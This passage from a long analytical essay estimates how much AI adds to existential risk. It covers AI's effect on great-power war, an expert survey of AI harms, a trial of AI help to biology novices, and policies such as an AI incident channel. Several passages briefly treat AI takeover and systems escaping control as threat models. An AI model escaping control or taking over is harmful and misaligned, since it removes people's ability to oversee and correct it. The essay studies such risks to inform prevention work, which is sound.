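The critic is probably right that Braumoeller's method exaggerates the danger, since deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. But the data come mostly from wars fought with rifles and artillery, so they are weak evidence about a war fought with engineered pathogens. They also cover only deaths in war, leaving out unrecoverable collapse and the harm that tension does to cooperation. The critic accepted that new weapons and indirect effects could justify a much higher figure. An estimate of AI's contribution therefore can't rely on past wars for its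 most important step.

### A worked estimate

The future-weapons route can still show how an estimate of AI's contribution would work. The values below are illustrative choices from within Clare's ranges. Suppose that states invent the new weapons with probability 0.6. Without a great-power war, someone uses them with probability 0.15, and their use is an existential catastrophe with probability 0.03. With a war, the last two figures rise to 0.5 and 0.05:

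Risk without a war = 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0027

Risk with a war = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.015

A war therefore adds 0.0123 to the probability of catastrophe. If AI raises the chance of war by five percentage points, say from 35% to 40%, then:

AI's contribution = 0.05 × 0.0123 ≈ 0.0006

This is about 0.06 percentage points, or one in 1,600. By the same method, eliminating the 35% chance of war would cut existential risk by about 0.43 percentage points. That is a quarter of the reduction Ord expects. A smaller figure is unsurprising because Ord's estimate also covers the dangers of a tense peace.

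The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Existential risk that AI adds, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.06 |
| AI raises the chance of war by 1 point | 0.01 |
| AI raises the chance of war by 15 points | 0.18 |
| Use and catastrophe are at the bottom of Clare's ranges | 0.004 |
| Use and catastrophe are at the top of Clare's ranges | 0.39 |
| AI lowers the chance of war by 5 points | −0.06 |

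The result is about 90 times higher at the top of Clare's ranges than at the bottom, even with AI's effect on the chance of war held fixed. Better research on whether AI causes wars would therefore leave most of the uncertainty. The effect on war is also hard to check, because we will observe only one twenty-first century, and a single war, or none, would fit a 35% chance about as well as a 40% chance.

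AI could affect other steps as well. If it helped scientists invent the weapons, raising the probability of their invention from 0.6 to 0.7, it would add about 0.12 points without making war more likely. That is twice its contribution through war in the example. Together, the two effects would add slightly more than the sum of their separate contributions, because the weapons AI helped invent would also be more likely to be used. AI could also make the weapons less dangerous, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines.

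### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

Researchers can also ask experts for the answer directly instead of building a chain. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

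The survey covered 24 risks from AI, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

Three of the risks resemble the indirect routes. Competitive dynamics refers to an AI race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. Power centralization covers both concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits. False information covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation had its own category.

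| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm in five years (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

These probabilities are far higher than the 1% to 2% total in Clare's model, but they are for much less severe harms. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like privacy or democracy.

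A loss of $100 billion equals about eight hours of world economic output. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that in 2005, and New Orleans survived. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster, but Covid killed many times more people without threatening humanity's long-term potential. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year.

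To turn the survey's figures into existential risk, one would need another probability:

Existential risk = Pr(catastrophic harm) × Pr(existential catastrophe | catastrophic harm)

The survey didn't cover the second term, the share of these catastrophes that would be existential. Competitive dynamics would pose a 1.7% existential risk if that share were one in ten, but only 0.0017% if it were one in 10,000. The share must also differ between risks. A permanent world dictatorship would count as catastrophic in the survey and would be existential by definition, while a $100 billion fraud would almost never be existential. Experts who gave the same probability may have been thinking of different events, so no single share would convert their answers into existential risk.

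The 24 figures can't be added up either. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. The figures also don't account for any good AI might do, because the survey asked only about harm.

Stricter definitions produce much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least around 800 million deaths, at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of the gap is probably due to who answered, because subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The survey was meant for comparing risks, and it is useful for that. It is also broader than the 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, which asked only how they would divide the risk between scenarios.

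### Which world to compare with

Even perfect forecasts would not produce a single figure for AI's contribution, because the figure depends on what scenario is used for comparison. Epidemiologists can compare today's smoking with no smoking, but the meaning of "no AI" is much less clear, since AI includes spam filters and medical scanners as well as systems that might find submarines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existential risk from causes other than AI itself is 6% this century if AI stays on its present course.

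| Comparison world | Existential risk from other causes | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops advanced AI | 5% | 1 point |
| AI is just as capable but has better safeguards and treaties | 4% | 2 points |
| The same AI arrives 20 years later | 5.5% | 0.5 points |

All three estimates of AI's contribution could be correct. The contribution is largest when compared with a world with safer AI, because people in that world keep the benefits, such as earlier detection of outbreaks, and avoid more of the harms. A government that can regulate AI but can't prevent it would learn more from this comparison than from a comparison with no AI. A government considering a pause needs the comparison with slower AI.

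The comparison with slower AI can make postponed risk look like removed risk. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years, so a 20-year delay pushes some of the danger past the end of the period. To avoid this, researchers could measure the risk over the same number of years after AI reaches a given level of ability, and count the risk before that point separately.

Imagined worlds also have to be specific. Saeri and colleagues used one sentence to describe the world with practical measures, because they worried that more detail would mislead people. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. When the experts lowered their estimate for competitive dynamics by ten points, some may have been thinking of an international treaty and others of a few safety standards.

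If AI were removed, other sources of tension might also grow in its place. The United States and China had reasons for rivalry before either cared much about AI, and without it they might compete over biotechnology or space weapons. An estimate that removes AI but holds every other source of tension constant would attribute some hostility to AI that would have existed anyway.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

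Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic ends civilisation. A specialist in biological risks would count this as an engineered pandemic, and a specialist in AI would count it as misuse of AI. If the terrorist belonged to a state's secret weapons programme, someone studying great-power war might count it too. Each classification would be correct, but adding the three estimates together would count the same catastrophe three times.

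Published estimates make it easy to count AI's contribution twice. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics covers a century in which he expects AI to advance greatly, so it presumably includes the risk from some pathogens that people will design with AI's help. If those pathogens account for a third of the risk, AI contributes 1.1 percentage points. Adding these points to Ord's total of one in six would count them twice, because the total already includes the risk from engineered pandemics.

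Overlap also affects intermediate steps. Kempkey and colleagues found five conditions that recur in their routes from smaller wars to catastrophe, including shorter decision times and the spread of AI abilities to more groups. They treat the routes separately and admit that this could make the total too low if the routes reinforce one another, or too high if one cause, such as the spread of AI, gets counted in several routes. Their judgements also concern the direction of a change rather than its size, so a "highly likely" increase means that a risk will probably go up, perhaps only slightly.

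One catastrophe can also prevent another. If AI systems took over in 2030, a nuclear war that people would otherwise have fought in 2060 might never happen. Someone who gives an early takeover a 50% chance could therefore roughly halve their estimate of the indirect risk from later decades, while someone who gives it a 1% chance would reduce theirs much less.

Researchers can avoid double counting in the total by asking how likely any existential catastrophe is with AI and without it. Each future then counts once, however many causes it has. But this question is much harder to answer directly than questions about particular routes, and the answer wouldn't show which routes mattered. Researchers who want both a total and a breakdown could assign each catastrophe to a single category when they add up the total, and report AI's share of each category separately.

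### Whether the net effect is harmful

The bracketed difference in the formula for AI's contribution can be negative, since AI could also reduce risk. Rendall and colleagues warn against an AI race, but they also list ways very capable AI could promote peace. Rapid growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, and AI advisers might be less prone than leaders to misjudge a rival out of fear or anger. Rendall and colleagues don't try to calculate whether these benefits would outweigh the dangers.

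Whether AI raises or lowers a risk overall is especially hard to determine when large effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose the harmful effects of AI raise the chance of a great-power war by five percentage points and the helpful ones lower it by four, and each figure has a standard error of three points. The best estimate is a net increase of one point, with a combined standard error of about 4.2 points, so there is only about a 60% chance that AI makes war more likely. A researcher who studied only the harmful effects would rightly be about 95% sure that those effects increase the risk.

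### Measuring single links

Researchers cannot run an experiment to measure AI's overall effect on existential risk, but they can test some of the individual steps by which AI might contribute to a catastrophe. For example, they can test whether AI helps untrained people do the laboratory work needed to make a virus. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also depends on practical skill.

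*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the trial, 77 participants had internet access and the leading AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

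The main test was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely.

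Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The models often made mistakes in the genetic sequences and materials they suggested. Participants with AI thought less of it as the weeks passed.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main test. The margin of error allows for a completion rate of about 17% with AI, roughly ten points higher than without it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since. It is therefore good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about today's models.

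The result was still informative because it surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of the group with AI would finish, and the virologists expected 40%. A causal chain that used these predictions would have made one link several times too strong.

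Correcting that link changed the final estimate much less. Before the forecasters learned the results, their median forecast was a 0.3% chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell to 0.2%, and nearly half didn't change their forecast. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecast only about doubled, to 0.7%. The smaller increase makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police, and many outbreaks wouldn't involve novices.

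Two other reports estimate how AI's abilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This comparison nearly isolates AI's contribution to the risk, but the experts may also have assumed that a world with such AI would have more advanced biotechnology in general, in which case some of the increase would have other causes.

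*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* builds a chain of estimates for attackers who act alone. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an average of 12,000 deaths a year. These figures imply that each epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. That would be a catastrophe by the Delphi survey's definition, but humanity would almost certainly recover from it.

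The probability that a deadly epidemic becomes unrecoverable is still a guess, as is the equivalent step in every chain in this section. Suppose a chain has four links, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the final estimate could be about nine times too high or too low. Measuring one link perfectly would reduce that only to about seven. The trial needed eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory to narrow the estimate for one of the easier links, and no experiment can measure how often humanity would fail to recover.

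## Does the idea help in deciding what to work on?

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that someone choosing a career may do better to work on great-power war than on detecting asteroids. Ord estimates that asteroids pose an existential risk of about one in a million per century, and that great-power war contributes about one in 60. On these numbers, the suggestion is almost certainly right, because preventing war would have to be about 17,000 times harder for detecting asteroids to be the better choice.

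Most choices are much closer, so the size of a factor doesn't settle them. A small risk that a few people could halve may deserve more effort than a large one that nobody knows how to change.

### What one more person can achieve

Anyone deciding where to work needs to know how much risk their own effort would remove. *A Critique of The Precipice* describes a common method, which multiplies three quantities:

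Risk removed by one more person = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the risk removed by solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% larger workforce would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person enlarges the workforce.

Some of the best numbers for a calculation of this kind concern nuclear weapons. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and how much certain policies would lower it. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, with and without a nonprofit spending $500 million to promote it.

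| Policy | Points of risk removed if adopted | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million | Points the money removes on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 0.85 | 15% | 25% | 0.085 |
| Fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 0.075 |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 0.01 |

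The figures are the experts' medians, except for the last column, which is the risk removed multiplied by the rise in the chance of adoption. The network would remove 70% more risk than the reviews, but funding either would reduce expected risk by almost the same amount, because the money would raise the reviews' chance of adoption more than the network's.

Multiplying medians is crude, and the superforecasters' answers give only 0.008 points for the network, about a tenth of the experts' figure. Most of these catastrophes would also not be existential. If one in 50 were, which is Ord's guess for a full-scale nuclear war, then by the experts' figures, spending $500 million on the network would cut existential risk by about 0.0017 points.

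### The case for working on factors

Lowering one factor can reduce several risks at once. In the 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict, Clare imagines a "tension metre" that measures hostility between the strongest states. Its readings would have been high during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Tension also obstructs cooperation on other problems. In 2022, China left climate talks with the United States to protest what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

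Work on factors can also reduce risks that nobody has identified. Ord gives unforeseen dangers from human activity a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, the same as engineered pandemics. States on good terms are less likely to build or use a new weapon, even one that nobody has thought of yet. This is probably the best reason to work on factors, since nobody can specialise in a risk that hasn't been identified.

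Another argument is that work on a factor still helps if forecasts about particular risks are wrong. Suppose five dangers pose five points of existential risk in total, four from one danger and 0.25 from each of the others, but nobody knows which is the large one. A specialist who picks a danger at random and cuts it by 5% removes 0.2 points if it is the large one and about 0.01 if it isn't, or 0.05 on average. Someone who works on the factor and cuts all five by 1% removes 0.05 points for certain. Working on the factor makes the result more reliable but no larger on average, and the specialist does better on average if forecasts are even slightly informative.

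*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) counts keeping the peace as a "robustly positive" action, one that is very likely to help in a wide range of scenarios. That is a good reason to want peace, but it doesn't show how much one more person could do to keep it.

### The ten-times-harder argument

Clare's profile also contains the clearest argument against working on conflict. Clare counts five dangers that great-power conflict makes worse: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies, so reducing conflict would reduce all five. But Clare guesses that cutting the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than cutting a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount.

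If a specialist can cut one of the five risks by 10%, the same effort would cut the chance of conflict by only 1%. If the five risks are equally large, cutting each by 1% is worth as much as cutting one by 5%, half of what the specialist achieved. Clare concludes that most people should work on a specific risk unless they would be two or three times more effective at working on conflict. The conclusion reverses if reducing conflict is less than five times harder than reducing a specific risk.

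Clare calls this "a very rough calculation", and it overstates the case for working on conflict. It assumes that a 1% cut in conflict reduces each risk by a full 1%, as if conflict caused all of it. Elsewhere in the profile, Clare guesses that only about half of the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from escalation through a major conflict. If the same were true of all five risks, the conclusion would reverse at 2.5 times instead of five.

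The five risks are also far from equal. If conflict contributes C points of existential risk and a specific danger poses R points, working on conflict removes more risk when:

C / R > how many times harder it is to reduce conflict

This assumes that cutting the chance of conflict by 1% also cuts its contribution to existential risk by 1%. If great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, as Ord estimates, the answer depends heavily on what other work it is compared with.

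| Alternative | Ord's estimate, in points | Working on conflict is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1 | less than 17 times as hard |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 | less than half as hard |
| Unaligned AI | 10 | less than a sixth as hard |

If reducing conflict is ten times harder in every case, it is a better choice than working on nuclear war but a much worse one than working on pandemics or AI. Someone who thinks AI takeover is the main danger would put R for AI even higher.

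The large number of people already working on conflict is one reason to think it is hard to reduce. Clare estimates that there are about 13,000, mostly in the US government, and compares this with an earlier estimate of 400 people working on existential risk from AI. If every doubling of a workforce solves the same further share of a problem, one more person among 400 achieves more than 30 times as much as one more among 13,000. But the figure of 400 is old, and if 4,000 people worked on AI risk, one more would achieve only about three times as much. Multiplying either ratio by Clare's factor of ten would be a mistake, because a guess about how hard further progress is should already allow for crowding.

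The most useful qualification is that some tasks are easier than the average. Clare is more hopeful about narrower work, including crisis management, controlling dangerous weapons, and developing expertise in both AI and US-China relations. Someone could therefore accept the argument that conflict in general is ten times harder to work on and still work on a crisis hotline.

### Is everything a risk factor?

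Almost anything can be called an existential risk factor, including greed, short election cycles and poor sleep among leaders. Society's neglect of existential risk might be the largest factor. Most of the risk might disappear if governments and voters gave the subject the attention it deserved, so neglect could contribute nearly as much risk as all the specific dangers combined. But knowing that wouldn't help anyone decide what to work on.

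Public health has the same problem with poverty, which contributes to a vast range of diseases. Smoking is a more useful factor because doctors know how it damages the lungs, roughly how many people it kills and that less of it is better, and governments can tax cigarettes. A useful existential risk factor should pass similar tests:

- A stated causal path. Someone can list the steps from the factor to an existential catastrophe.
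- A plausible size. The effect is still worth having after allowing for every step that might not happen.
- A known direction. Reducing the factor would probably lower total risk.
- An available action. Particular people could do something about it that they would not have done anyway.

Estimating the size of an effect can weaken the case for a plausible story. In the nuclear survey, the median participant would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe on learning that missile submarines would become more detectable by 2030. Many participants did expect an effect but disagreed about its direction. This result is a reason not to give submarine tracking too much weight. It does not refute the concern, because the participants were considering only a few years of progress, and a fleet of five submarines would remain a strong deterrent until detection became very good.

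In foreign policy, it is often unclear whether an action would raise or lower risk. Some researchers argue that large nuclear arsenals make major wars less likely but smaller ones more likely, because leaders expect the smaller ones to stay small. If so, cutting arsenals could make a great-power war less destructive but more likely. Williams and colleagues found that 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would raise the risk, for instance by slowing decisions in a crisis. An action is worth taking despite such doubts if it will probably do more good than harm.

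Society's neglect of existential risk is too broad to pass the test of action. A narrower problem, such as having no minister responsible for preparing for engineered pandemics, can pass because a government could fix it within a year. AI as a whole also fails the test of action, since a hospital scanner needs different rules from a submarine tracker. It fails the test of direction too, because it could raise or lower the overall risk from other causes. The claim that AI is an existential risk factor is therefore too broad to guide anyone's work, but narrower claims about particular uses of AI can pass all four tests.

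### Three actions compared

Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would block a short path to war, in which a system mistakes a false alarm for an attack and nobody stops the launch. This would fairly clearly reduce the risk of nuclear war, although some strategists think automatic retaliation would deter attackers. The rule should cover launch decisions but not necessarily early warning, where AI might reduce false alarms. The reduction in risk is modest, because a human leader can still act on false information.

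Several nuclear states, including the United States and China, have already promised to keep people in control, so another promise from them would add little. Fail-safe reviews could do more by checking whether a state's procedures match its promises. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific leaders, points out that these reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. The United States finished one in 2024, according to *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* from NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. NTI has also promoted such reviews abroad since 2023, including through workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Sceptics in the survey replied that nuclear states already review their own systems, and that reviews do little about deliberate attacks.

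Governments could also test any AI that advises leaders in a crisis. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes testing these systems before deployment for a tendency to escalate and for bias about particular countries. Neither the US nor China would have to share its models or military secrets.

**A crisis channel for AI incidents.** If an AI system malfunctions and attacks power grids in several countries, one government may think that another ordered the attack. A quick message from someone who understands the system could prevent retaliation. Elmgren and Koh explain in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* why existing links between Washington and Beijing aren't good enough. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice before a call. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy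 in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

However, hotlines can work between enemies. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, according to the security magazine War on the Rocks. The nuclear experts' median estimate was that a crisis network would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, but that network would include every nuclear state and carry messages about any crisis. A channel between two countries for AI incidents would probably reduce the risk by much less.

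Campaigning for a U.S.-China channel on AI incidents has been nearly useless since September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set one up. It was still useful more than two years earlier, when Ruhl (2024) argued for a channel in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. The remaining task is to make the channel work. The two governments don't even use the same name for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", where SI is short for super intelligence, and the Chinese government on "AI incidents".

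Elmgren and Koh recommend giving the channel to civilian agencies, limiting it to technical facts and using it regularly between emergencies. The history of similar talks supports much of this. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Talks can easily lapse without a regular schedule. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

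Tools for checking the origin of media would help people trust genuine evidence in a crisis. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature to each video, and software can later check that nobody has altered it. But the link to existential catastrophe is indirect, and nobody has measured how much better a society with these tools would handle an emergency.

The direction of the effect is less certain than it seems, because signatures could make people distrust genuine videos that lack them. In the earlier example of a video showing an attack on a village, easy fakery left viewers only 25% sure that the attack had happened. If half of all genuine videos carry a signature and one fake in 30 carries a forged one, a signed video should make the viewer about 83% sure, but an unsigned one only about 15%. The tools would help a government with modern equipment more than a villager with an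 old phone. Cheap signing in every phone would solve much of this problem, and phone makers could introduce it without waiting for a treaty.

### How the four views would rank them

People who hold the four views have not ranked these three actions, but their arguments suggest an order.

| View | Most useful | Next | Least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is the main danger | Incident channel | Launch decisions | Media tools |
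| AI also raises other catastrophic risks | Incident channel | Launch decisions | Media tools |
| Smaller harms accumulate | Media tools | Incident channel | Launch decisions |
| Indirect effects are small or positive | Launch decisions | Incident channel | Media tools |

Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover would value the channel because governments could use it to warn each other about a system that had escaped control, but would rank all three actions far below slowing AI development or learning to control it. Someone who thinks AI also raises other catastrophic risks would rank the channel higher, because it could prevent a war as well as help with an escaped system.

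Kasirzadeh's argument supports working on media tools over a rule about launches, because the tools protect an ability that a society needs in any crisis, while the rule removes only one trigger for a collapse. The channel would do little about accumulated harm, since Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event and exclude problems that build up slowly.

Someone who expects humanity to recover from almost any war would think that none of the three does much to reduce existential risk. They could still support the launch rule because it takes few resources and a nuclear war would kill millions. If they think AI makes the world safer overall, they would also want to keep AI in early-warning systems.

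### Where work on factors helps with direct risk, and where it conflicts

The incident channel can reduce both direct and indirect AI risk. Elmgren and Koh want it to cover loss of control and model theft as well as malfunctions that look like attacks. A diplomat could therefore support it without deciding whether takeover or war is the greater danger. Better relations between states also help with both kinds of risk, since they make war less likely and make it easier to agree on slowing AI down.

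Other projects reduce one risk and raise the other. Tighter security around AI models makes theft harder, but it could also convince a rival that it will never catch up. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a takeover, but enforcing it against a nuclear power could start a war.

Slowing AI down could conflict with work on other risks even if every country agreed to it. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could protect them from pandemics and other dangers, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each extra year of research would lower the existential risk from AI by about one percentage point. Another year of exposure to natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage would add only about 0.003 points.

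Dangerous new technologies other than AI matter more. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to put their total risk at about 8% this century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if it is spread evenly. By these numbers, a delay removes about 12 times as much risk as it adds. A delay would add more risk than it removed if research on controlling AI progressed so slowly that a year of it removed less than 0.08 points, or if another technology became much more dangerous in the meantime. People who want to slow AI down therefore have a reason to support work on preventing engineered pandemics too, because the safer the world is from other technologies, the less risk a delay adds.
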